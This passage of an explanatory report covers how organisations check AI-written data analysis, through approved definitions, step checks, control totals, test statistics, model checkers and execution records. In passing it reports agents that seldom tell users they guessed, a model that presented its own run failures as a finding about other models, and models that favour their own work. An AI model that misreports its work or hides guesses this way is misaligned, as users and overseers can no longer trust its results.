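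Some output gets hardly any review. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports that 35% of workers surveyed said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed over 1,000 employed American adults.

Reviewers may not know that AI was involved. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports a survey by university researchers of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. A manager who thinks a colleague calculated a figure by hand might look for typing mistakes but not check which definition the AI used.

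Databox also tested its respondents by giving them an AI-written business summary with three errors, the data they needed to check it, and a list of six possible problems, only three of which were real. Only 5% found all three errors, while 51% found one and 25% found none. On average, people found about one of the three errors, even though picking from a list is easier than finding errors unaided. Some respondents (14%) marked a correct average as wrong, so making people more suspicious can also lead them to reject correct figures.

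### When review works

Recalculating figures from the source data seems to help people find errors. Among the respondents who engaged with Databox's test, those who had recently recalculated AI figures from the original data found nearly three times as many errors as those who had asked a second AI. Only 23% of all respondents had recalculated figures this way, compared with 37% who had asked another AI. These groups are small, and people who recalculate figures may be better with numbers to begin with. Macabacus found that 85% of its respondents already spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it goes to a client.

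How employers judge staff can also affect whether they accept errors. In Le and Kunz's last experiment, an AI-written letter blamed a customer's home power supply for a broken television, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the set. Among participants who read that their employer would judge them on following the claims procedure, the more complacent were more inclined to accept wrong output. There was no such link among participants who read that they would be judged on results, such as customer satisfaction. A company that only asks staff to tick a box marked "reviewed" is closer to judging them on procedure.

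Warnings can work when they concern a specific, checkable problem. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarised academic sources inaccurately and struggled with complex mathematics. The warning about summaries made students significantly more likely to check them, but the one about mathematics had no significant effect.

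Some readers have a strong reason to look for AI errors. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 47% of the investors in Workiva's survey actively look for them in company disclosures. Knowing the subject also helps readers spot errors, as it helped Chris Rudge spot the invented book in Deloitte's report.

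## Checks built in before a result is shown

Because readers miss so many errors, some developers build checks into the software that produces the result. A company can set its definitions before anyone asks a question, a tool can write out its interpretation of the user's request before it builds a screen, and software can inspect an agent's steps while the agent works.

### Approved definitions

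In the earlier example, a model had to guess what "revenue per active customer" meant. The right answer was 200, but two plausible queries returned 500 and 133.33. A semantic layer removes most of the guessing, because someone at the company writes the definition once. It might look like this:

```yaml
revenue_per_active_customer:
  total: SUM(invoices.amount)
  divide_by: COUNT(DISTINCT customers.id)
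  required_filters:
    - customers.status = 'active'
    - customers.plan <> 'trial'
  allowed_joins:
    - invoices.customer_id = customers.id
  customers_without_invoices: include
  date_column: invoices.issued
```

When a manager asks the question, the model only has to pick this measure from a list and set the dates to last quarter. Ordinary software then looks up the definition and writes the query. The query can't produce the 500, because the definition doesn't allow a join to the contacts table, or the 133.33, because the software always adds the trial filter. If no measure on the list fits the question, the software should return an error.

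The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes this as replacing an ill-posed task, translating any sentence into SQL, with the easier task of matching a sentence to approved concepts. The model can still choose the wrong concept, such as "revenue per customer", or the wrong quarter, and the software will then correctly calculate something the manager didn't ask for.

Some products called semantic layers only give the model a document to read and don't enforce anything. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, distinguish these from layers in which software builds the query. They tested a short document, about 4 kilobytes, on 100 questions about a retail database. It contained rules such as which table to use for online sales. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 45.5% to 50.5% of the questions correctly without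 the document and 67.7% to 68.7% with it.

That is a large gain from a page or two of text, though nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers.

*GROUND* describes a system in which the model writes the query and software checks it before it runs. The software checks, among other things, that the query uses the approved formula and joins, includes the required filters and stays within the data that the user may see. If a check fails, the model receives a list of the faults and can revise the query up to three times or decline to answer.

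The main test had 82 answerable questions about a fictional group of car dealers, and all the systems used Claude Opus 4.8. With only the database schema, the model got none of them right. That score partly reflects missing information, because "service revenue" counted only closed, posted, retail work at active dealers, and this could not be inferred from the schema. With the approved definitions, the model got 50% right, and the full system got 95.1%.

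The checks can't explain most of that last increase. They led to revisions on only 9 of the 82 questions, so they could have changed at most about 11% of the answers. The full system also received information that the definitions-only version lacked, including which dealers each user was allowed to see.

Enforcement mattered more for consistency. In a harder test with four models, none of the full system's queries broke a filter or access rule, although the test used the same checks for scoring and would not have counted any violation they couldn't detect. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, got only 25% of the answers right, because a query can follow every rule and still be wrong. In all three runs, Opus 4.8 invented a formula for year-over-year change, a measure the company had not approved. The software had no rule against this and relied on the model to detect that the measure was undefined.

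In the main test, the full system used about five times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as the version with only the schema. Most of the extra text was the definitions, which the model received with every question.

### The dbt benchmark

The best-known recent comparison comes from dbt Labs, which sells an enforced semantic layer. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) used 11 questions about a fictional insurance company and ran each one 20 times. In one condition, the model received the full schema and wrote its own SQL. In the other, it chose measures and breakdowns from the layer, and dbt's software wrote the SQL.

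| Data | Model | Text-to-SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Original tables | GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| With three added tables | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| With three added tables | GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.1% | 100% |

The 72.7% comes from 8 of the 11 questions, which both models answered correctly through the layer in every run. They got the other three wrong every time because, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, those questions needed joins that the layer couldn't express. A company that allowed only the layer would have missed some correct answers, since when the models wrote their own SQL, Sonnet 4.6 got those three questions right in 70% of its attempts and GPT-5.3 Codex got them right every time.

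dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) points out that text-to-SQL attempts such questions without any awareness that the joins are difficult. The user therefore can't tell a lucky answer from a reliable one.

For the last two rows of the table, Ganz and Perigaud had a language model prepare the fewest new tables and definitions it could to cover all 11 questions. The layer was therefore built for the test, whereas a real company has to write its definitions before it knows what staff will ask. The new tables also helped the models that wrote their own SQL, raising Sonnet 4.6 from 64.5% to 90.0%. The layer then added only 8.2 points, so a company with untidy data might gain more from tidying it than from buying a semantic layer.

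Ganz and Perigaud say that the layer reports when it can't answer a question and "never silently returns wrong data." But when they explain the method, they guarantee a correct query only if the model picks the right measure and breakdown. In a preliminary comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 87% of the answerable questions correctly using the layer. They don't say whether the failures were error messages or wrong numbers.

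Eleven questions are also too few to rank products. Repeating each question 20 times shows whether a model is consistent, but it doesn't add new kinds of questions. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 for a rival system from Bodo. Muller-Molina gives dbt's best result as 98.2%, leaving out the 100% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Bodo's system examines the database automatically to work out the joins and column meanings, and needs none of the three added tables. If two such different designs can both answer every question correctly, the test can't show which would do better on a company's own data.

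### Missing and wrong definitions

A semantic layer can answer only the questions that its definitions cover. If a manager asks for revenue per active customer by sales representative, and nobody has defined how customers relate to representatives, a strict layer returns nothing. Ganz and Perigaud recommend the layer for company-wide measures and for figures that go to boards and auditors, and text-to-SQL for exploration. This division is sensible as long as the screen shows which method produced the number, because staff may otherwise trust a guess as much as an approved figure.

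A wrong definition is more dangerous than a missing one. If the person who wrote the definition above had forgotten the trial filter, every dashboard, report and chat answer that used it would show 133.33. Staff who compared two reports would see the same wrong figure in both and might trust it more. They would not have the kind of clue that OpenAI's employee had when two dashboards disagreed.

The TechTarget guest article *Why the rush to replace dashboards with AI is a mistake* argues that a wrong answer from a poorly defined layer is harder to detect than a wrong number in a chart, because somebody usually audits a dashboard's SQL. But companies can also audit definitions, and there are far fewer definitions than queries.

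A correction to the layer also applies to every later question. An early version of *GROUND* returned an empty result for the fourth quarter of 2025 because it searched for "Q4 2025" in a column that stored "2025-Q4". The developer fixed this by adding one rule about dates to the layer. Someone at the company still has to decide on the right definition, and the sales and finance departments may disagree.

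### A specification before the interface

A semantic layer doesn't record what a particular user wants to do with a measure. For what-if tools, Gathani and colleagues add a specification, a structured statement of the analysis that the model writes before any screen exists. For their question about advertising in Division B, the main content would be:

| Part of the specification | Value |
|---|---|
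| Scope | Division B, weeks with fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions |
| Inputs to change | Paid views and Google impressions |
| Outcome | Sales |
| Objective | More than $950,000 |

The workflow has two stages. In the first, the model decides which of 11 kinds of analysis the question calls for and fills in the specification. In the second, ordinary software checks that the specification is valid in form and builds the screen from it. If a required part is missing or in the wrong place, the software stops and identifies that part. Otherwise, it handles the same specification the same way every time. For example, it always applies the scope before it trains the prediction model. GPT-5's own code had not done this when its output showed the sales target as out of reach.

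The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each write specifications for all 405 questions, 1,215 in total. Of these, 637 (52%) were correct. Of the 578 wrong ones, 58 failed to produce a screen, so the check on form caught about a tenth of the errors. The other 520 would have produced working screens that showed the wrong analysis. For example, one question asked about the open rate for transactional emails, but the specification didn't restrict the results to those emails, so the screen showed the rate for all emails.

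After a round of repairs, 80.42% of the specifications were correct, but this figure relied on known right answers. Two people compared every specification with an agreed answer and identified any errors. The model that had written a faulty specification then received the name of the error, instructions for fixing it and two or three worked examples. Only wrong specifications went through this process, so it could not have damaged correct ones.

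The starting figure of 52.42% already reflected some human help, because the researchers had reviewed 119 questions on which the models and people disagreed about the kind of analysis, and had corrected the models' mistakes.

An office has no answer key, so the software or the user would have to find the errors. The researchers tested whether models could find them. In their published counts, the models caught 145 of 215 wrong specifications but also flagged 87 of 190 correct ones. They were even worse at identifying the type of error, which the repair step needs. Repairs also caused new errors, for example when a model fixed one part of a specification and changed the part next to it. An automatic version would therefore probably score well below 80.42%, at least with these models, which are much weaker than those of December 2026.

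A specification makes a model's misunderstandings easier to find, because a person can read a few lines instead of a whole program. Gathani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't make the model better at understanding questions, and they haven't tested whether ordinary users can spot the misunderstandings. The marketing staff in Virk and Liu's study were better at noticing wrong steps than missing ones, which gives some reason for optimism. If a form showed "Spending limit: none", a forgotten limit would appear as a wrong statement that the user could see.

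### When to ask the user

A specification can only match what the user meant if the question makes their meaning clear. The coders at first disagreed on 179 of the what-if questions, most often over whether a question concerned all the data or only part of it. When a question has more than one reasonable reading, the system should ask the user which one they meant.

Agents often predict the wrong thing when a request is ambiguous. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) removed the information about what to predict from 51 prediction tasks. In one task about bicycle hire, the instruction "predict count" became "predict value", and the data had two columns that could be the value, one of which was invented. Five agents, including ones running on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks.

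Nobody could have known which column was right, so guessing would give about the same result. The fault was that the agents hardly ever told the user they had guessed. At most 4% of their final answers flagged the choice in a way that let the user change it.

The researchers then let each agent ask one question before starting, and another model answered it truthfully. The agents used the right column in 71–96% of tasks, up from 26–55%. Real colleagues are slower to answer and sometimes unsure, so the benefit at work would be smaller.

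The agents were poor at judging when to ask. When told to ask freely, they also asked about tasks that were already clear, and 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions about those tasks concerned style. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost perfectly on the missing columns, asking in 94% of the unclear tasks and none of the clear ones. But GPT-5.4, given the same instruction, never asked in a separate set of tasks that didn't state how the results would be scored.

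It may be better to ask the user a question only when the answer would change the result. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes a system that writes a query for each possible reading of a question, runs them all and drops readings that give identical results. If different results remain, it shows the user how they differ. In the earlier case where the company billed customer A in three instalments, the system could ask, "Do you want the average per customer (200) or per invoice (100)?" Most managers could answer that without knowing SQL.

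This method saves the user from pointless questions, but it can fail in reports that run every week. If A had received a single invoice for 300, both averages would be 200 and the system wouldn't ask. The following month, the two readings could then give different averages without anyone noticing. For a recurring report, it would be safer to settle the meaning at the start, even if both readings give the same result at first. *AskWise* (2026) considers a related problem, in which a value missing from the data determines whether the system needs to ask.

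*Beyond Correctness* (2026) suggests two other ways to find good questions. One is to have the model draft the full query, then ask about the choices it made with the least confidence. The other is to compare two independently written queries and ask about the differences. The second method fails if both queries rest on the same assumption, as sometimes happened with models in Gathani's study.

If the company has already decided what "active" means, the system should use that definition and display it beside the result instead of asking again. It should save its questions for things that only the user knows.

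### Checks while the agent works

A data agent may work with files that nobody has defined measures for, so Yan and colleagues built RADAR to check the agent's individual steps. The agent has to submit each operation in a fixed form, which for a query includes the SQL, the input tables and a name for the result. RADAR records what each operation returned, such as the columns and the number of rows, and uses these records to check the next operation.

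RADAR's join rule rejects a query before it runs if it combines two tables of several rows each without specifying how to match them. The agent must then either specify the match or confirm that it wants every combination. This rule would have stopped the agent that turned two top-five lists into 25 rows.

The rule for filters is more cautious. Suppose an agent looks at the first 100 rows of a customer table and sees only "USA" and "Canada" in the country column. A filter for "Mexico" may still be correct, because the Mexican customers could start at row 101. Rejecting every value missing from the preview would block good queries.

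RADAR therefore rejects a value only after the agent has obtained a complete list of the column's values. It first counts the different values in the column, ignoring blanks, and then checks that the list contains exactly that many. If the count is 2 and the list is "USA" and "Canada", a filter for "United States" can't match anything, so RADAR rejects it and sends the two real values back to the agent. The rule doesn't work for columns with too many values to list, such as customer names.

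If RADAR lacks the evidence for a check, or doesn't support that type of SQL, it skips the check and lets the query run. A query that passes may therefore not have been checked at all. When a query runs but returns no rows, RADAR sends the agent a warning with details of the values involved. It doesn't reject the result, because sometimes there are no matching records.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR on the same 1,054 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both.

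| Outcome | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks without a result | 84 | 24 |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Transformation errors fell by more than two-thirds. Errors of scope or selection hardly changed, dropping from about 171 cases to about 161 (calculated from the percentages), and made up more than half of RADAR's remaining silent errors. This makes sense, because a faulty join often leaves evidence in the data, such as too many rows. If an agent analyses all customers when the user meant only paying ones, nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

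The revenue example shows the same limits. The join to the contacts table specified how to match the rows, so RADAR's rule for joins wouldn't have stopped it. The query that lacked the trial filter contained no impossible value to reject. A correct definition in a semantic layer would have prevented both errors.

RADAR's improvement came partly from its checks and partly from its different way of finding and reading files. When the researchers switched off the checks and their feedback, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead removed the extracts from tables and documents that RADAR normally gives the agent at the start, silent errors rose to 409. Helping the agent read the right material was therefore at least as useful as checking its queries.

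On one of the three test collections, RADAR did worse than DS-STAR on easy questions (80.6% against 86.1%) but much better on hard ones (47.1% against 22.8%). It also cost less, at $1.16 against $3.47 for the 104 KramaBench tasks. With the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, its KramaBench score rose only slightly, from 0.723 to 0.738, which suggests that a better model alone wouldn't remove most of the remaining errors.

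### Approved components

Companies can also limit a model to a catalogue of approved components, as in Google's A2UI. The software can check that each component the model requests is in the catalogue and has the properties it needs, such as a title and a list of numbers, and block any that fail. This prevents many broken layouts and keeps unapproved code out of the interface.

None of these checks covers what the numbers mean. Gathani's software uses a fixed set of charts and controls, but a stray minus sign still turned the ranking upside down. A stricter catalogue could accept only figures that come from a named measure in the semantic layer and print that name on the card, so readers could at least see which definition the card uses.

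An approved slider or button can also have no effect on the result it should change. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) describe a shop page that displays "Discount applied!" when a customer enters a promotional code but leaves the total the same. Their tool lets people who don't program click on a button and then on whatever it should change. The tool then searches the code for any route through which the button could fail to make that change.

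In a test on four applications generated with Claude Code, FlowCheck caught all 30 faults that the researchers had planted, with no false alarms. When models were simply asked to find the faults, the best result was 26, by Claude Opus 4.7. The planted faults broke rules the researchers had already written for FlowCheck, so the perfect score shows that the tool works as designed, not that it finds every kind of fault. It could fully check for 11 of the 23 failures that arose naturally in an earlier part of the study.

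FlowCheck traces where a number comes from but doesn't check the arithmetic. If the customer's discount code should take 20% off and the page takes off 2%, the page still passes because the total changes and depends on the code.

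## Testing results against independent evidence

To catch a page that takes 2% off a price instead of 20%, somebody has to know the correct price from another source. Companies can get this evidence from their accounts, past results, or small examples worked out by hand, and each source exposes different errors.

### Control totals

A control total is a figure from a trusted independent source that a result must match. In the revenue example, the company's ledger shows 400 in invoices for the quarter, but the query that joined customers to their contacts returned 1,000. Comparing the two totals would expose the duplicated rows. The same check also works with 4,000 customers.

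The query that wrongly counted the trial account passes the same test, because its total is still 400. An average needs a control total for both the sum and the count, so to catch this error the company also needs one for the number of customers, such as the number of paid accounts in its billing system.

The source also has to be independent. If the ledger and the dashboard both read from a copy of the invoices that is missing Friday's entries, they will show the same low figure. Errors can also cancel out in the total, for example when a query assigns an invoice to the wrong region. Comparing each region separately would reveal this.

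A query's total can legitimately differ from the ledger's. The ledger may record revenue when the company delivers a service, while the query uses the invoice date. But accepting any gap of up to 1% for this reason could hide an error, because a query that drops the last day of a quarter loses about that much. Working out how much of the gap comes from timing is safer than ignoring every small difference.

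### Closed periods and known answers

A company can also test the tool by asking it about a quarter whose figures the finance department has already settled. This checks the whole process, including the choice of tables and the definition of an active customer.

The records may have changed since the quarter closed. If a trial customer has since bought a subscription and the database stores only the current plan, a correct query will now count that customer in the old quarter too. The company therefore needs a copy of the data from when the quarter closed. If the tool can search company documents, the tester should also hide the old report, because the model could copy the figure from it.

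Small invented datasets are better for catching rare errors, because the tester decides what they contain. The three accounts in the revenue example make a good test. Anyone can work out that the answer is 200, and both faulty queries return something else. But if each customer had only one contact and there were no trial accounts, both faulty queries would return 200 and pass.

Good test data includes boundary cases, which sit at the edge of a rule. An invoice issued at 3 p.m. on the last day of the quarter would expose a query that stops at the start of that day. In the school-trips application, a tester could enter a child who turns six on the day of enrolment. Testing should also include deliberate failures. If a tester switches off the exchange-rate service and the tool still shows a total in dollars, it may be using a made-up rate of 1.0.

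### Relations that must hold

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, but people know how two answers should relate. For example, revenue by region should add up to total revenue. Comparing them can reveal that a report leaves out customers with no region on record. It can't reveal an error that affects the regions and the total alike, such as counting every invoice three times.

Correct regional figures don't always sum to the total. Averages can't be summed this way, and regional customer counts can exceed the total because a customer with offices in two regions may be counted once in each.

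Another method is to change a copy of the data in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then run the query again. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. If customer A gets one more contact who has logged in, revenue per customer should stay the same, but the result of the query with the faulty join rises from 500 to 650. If the company gains a second free trial account, the result of the query without the trial filter drops from 133.33 to 100. The tester can catch both errors without knowing that the right answer is 200, but has to think of changes that will expose them.

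| Test | Query joined to contacts | Query including the trial account |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue matches the ledger (400) | Fails, with 1,000 | Passes |
| Customer count matches billing (2) | Passes | Fails, with 3 |
| Regions add up to total revenue | Passes | Passes |
| An extra contact changes nothing | Fails, with 650 | Passes |
| An extra trial account changes nothing | Passes | Fails, with 100 |

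### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose a company asks its tool 60 test questions and every answer is right. If the tool's error rate were 5%, it would have a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, and about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of answering all 60 correctly. So a rate much above 5% is unlikely, but the company can't rule out a rate just below it.

More generally, a tool with error rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound on the error rate. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the tests haven't shown that.

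| Clean tests | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong answers a week at that rate, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 15% | 30 |
| 60 | 5% | 10 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five weeks |

The bound holds only if the tests are independent of each other. GPT-5.3 Codex gave 220 correct answers in dbt Labs' benchmark, but they covered only 11 different questions. For 11 tests without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 24%, compared with 1.4% for 220 independent tests.

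The test questions also have to represent what staff ask, so the best source is a random sample from the tool's log. A developer who makes up questions will probably choose clear ones, and agents such as DS-STAR do far better on easy questions than on hard ones.

If one of the 60 tests fails, the developer will fix the tool and run them again. A clean second run shows that the fix worked, but it doesn't support the 5% bound, because the developer has now adjusted the tool to those questions. To support the bound, the developer needs a clean run on 60 new questions.

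An analyst also has to work out the right answers, which would take 75 hours for 300 questions at 15 minutes each. That may be worthwhile for a tool that produces figures for the board, but hardly for a chart that one person looks at once.

### One success and repeated success

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so testers often repeat a question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this repetition reveals. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions (544 in total) that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools, and the researchers calculated how often a model would get everything right.

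| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at each question in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, requiring four correct answers instead of one lowers the score by only 0.3 points. When it gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong every time, so a user who asks the same question four times and receives the same answer learns very little. Repeating a question is more useful with weaker models. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

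Changing a question slightly revealed more errors than repeating it. In most groups of four similar questions where one of the 12 best models made any error, the model erred on only one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. So after checking a tool's revenue figure for the north, checking the south is better than asking about the north again.

These failure rates are higher than an office should expect on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters for a tool that reads charts or scanned invoices but much less for one that writes SQL.

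For a recurring report, a company can avoid some of this variation by saving a tested query and rerunning it instead of having the model write a new one each week.

### Tests that models write

Good tests take time to write, so people may want a model to write them. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on this task, using 173 faulty programs that models had written for programming-contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests, so its fault wasn't obvious. Each of the 12 models had to write a test that a correct program would pass and the faulty one would fail.

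When the researchers told the models that the program had a bug, 86% of the test inputs were valid, but only 61% of the tests exposed the bug. Many of the other tests used inputs for which the correct and buggy programs give the same answer, as they would for a test company with no trial accounts. When the models first had to decide whether there was a bug, the success rate fell to 50%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the original problems, more than any other model, but exposed only 48% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 exposed 75% of the bugs, although it solved fewer of the problems (74%).

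Poor tests can also do harm. Models told that a program was faulty repaired it 47.6% of the time with no test, but 41.6% of the time when they wrote their own test first. This difference disappeared when the tests were good.

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones are probably better at writing tests. But office requests rarely state exactly what the program should do, as contest problems do. If a model wrongly counts trial accounts as active customers, it will write the wrong query and then a test that checks for the wrong figure, 133.33.

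In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs by seven agent systems and confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed its tests but still had a security weakness. In one case, an agent had to fix a program that ran commands typed in by users. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the unsafe command. The available tests passed because they contained only harmless inputs.

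Nearly half of the 170 cases were omissions, such as a missing protection. Some of the systems had an AI reviewer, which failed to stop these cases. That is partly true by definition, since a weakness the reviewer had caught and fixed wouldn't be among the 170. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the faults concerned security, so the study can't show how often a current agent's tests miss a wrong figure.

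### A second model as the checker

Another common approach is to have a second model accept or reject the first one's answers. Suppose the first model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the second model wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones. The benefit then depends on how many of the wrong answers the second model catches.

| | Checker catches 80% of wrong answers | Checker catches 30% |
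|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 70 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Answers rejected | 125 | 75 |

The catch rate could fall to 30% if the two models share mistakes, for instance if both count trial accounts as active customers. The company might not notice, because a checker that misses more errors rejects fewer answers, and a manager who sees only the number of rejections could conclude that the tool had improved.

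A company can measure what share of errors a checker catches by mixing answers it knows are wrong into the checker's work. These should be real mistakes the tool has made, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

A model's judgment of its own work is especially doubtful. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Stronger models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce models' bias toward their own work and sometimes increased it.

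A checker who only compared a report with its data would also miss some mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Because the 22% figure was accurate, a checker would have to rerun some of the failed cases with a higher token limit to find the real cause.

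### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option more often than the one-third of the time expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, so better models may share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes.

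A vote among many models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted.

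*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

Multiple-choice questions probably overstate how often models would agree on a wrong business figure, because the questions offer only a few wrong options and one may be especially tempting. A revenue total can be wrong in many ways, so two models that reach the same wrong number must have made the same choices. Models can still make the same wrong choices when a request has an obvious but wrong reading, as with the marketing campaign in Gathani and colleagues' study.

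It may seem sensible to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested a similar idea with 15 models from five families. They looked at how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a proportion p of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the proportion that both accept is:

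p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models each accepted 10% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept only 1% of false claims. In the main comparison, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, which would raise that share to 4.2% and 3.3%. Mixing families helps a little, but still lets through several times as many errors as independent checkers would.

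The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was even less reliable. Under one way of reading the models' judgements, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. Under another, same-family pairs did slightly better, at 8.4% against 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so picking an accurate checker matters much more than picking one from another family.

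All 15 models were free for anyone to download, and the largest such models lag behind the best commercial ones. These family comparisons also used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the written answers of GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It found that the models shared some confident errors, but the sample was small and some of the overlap was not statistically significant.

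Gorbett and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the written answers, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. For the rest, at least one model was consistently wrong, so the test could not distinguish its answers from correct ones.

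A checker is likely to be more useful if it has evidence that the first model lacked. Even a simple program would reject the figure of 1,000 if it had the ledger total. A second model is more likely to detect the missing trial filter if it has the approved definition of an active customer than if it has only the manager's question and the query.

### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the tool and its data as they were on the day of the test. Suppose the company later adds a second kind of free account, with a plan called "starter trial". The query excludes only accounts whose plan is exactly "trial", so it counts the new ones as paying customers. The query hasn't changed, and comparing total revenue with the ledger won't reveal the error, because free accounts bring in no revenue.

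Changes to the schema can be just as hard to see. If the amount column starts to include tax but keeps its name, the query still runs and revenue appears to rise. Renaming the column would crash the query and make the problem obvious.

The model behind a tool can also change without the company changing its own code. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but by the final evaluation, requests for that model went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Changing a model's settings can also affect its results. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for getting a whole group right every time fell from 97.5% to 55.1% when the researchers reduced its reasoning effort from high to low. Someone who lowers that setting to save money should test the model again, as they would a new one.

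Updating a tool or the data behind an agent can produce a plausible but wrong intermediate result, and agents often fail to notice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of error in *RITE* by taking recorded runs of nine e-commerce processes and replacing one intermediate result with a plausible wrong value. For example, a customer who mainly watches local football might be given the interest "blockchain" because one of the videos mentioned it.

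Ten recent models continued from that point and completed about half as many tasks as they did with the correct value. They did better when the researchers gave them a visible failure instead. When a small program prompted the agents to check earlier results, they noticed problems and fetched the data again more often, but their final answers improved only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues excluded outdated values from the test because an agent can't tell that a value is old unless it has something to compare it with. A company can supply that comparison by checking its control totals every time it runs a report. These checks take little effort and can catch unannounced changes to the data.

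The full set of known-answer and boundary tests only needs to run when someone changes the model, the instructions or the schema. It should run on a frozen copy of the data, so that if the answer for a closed quarter changes after a model update, the data can't be the cause. But a frozen copy won't contain the new "starter trial" plan, so whoever adds the plan also has to add an account on that plan to the test data.

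## Records, inventories and audits

A colleague may ask in December how a sales manager arrived at a revenue figure in October. Retesting the tool won't show this, because the data will have changed, and perhaps the query and the model too. The colleague needs an execution record, a stored account of the data, definitions, code and results behind an output that is complete enough to rerun the analysis.

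### A record for the revenue example

This record belongs to the query that failed to exclude trial accounts:

```yaml
request: "Average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts"
data_snapshot: billing database as of 5 October 2026, 06:00
definitions:
  revenue: invoices issued from 1 July to 30 September 2026
  active_customer: status is 'active' and plan is not 'trial'
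code: |
  SELECT SUM(i.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
  FROM customers c
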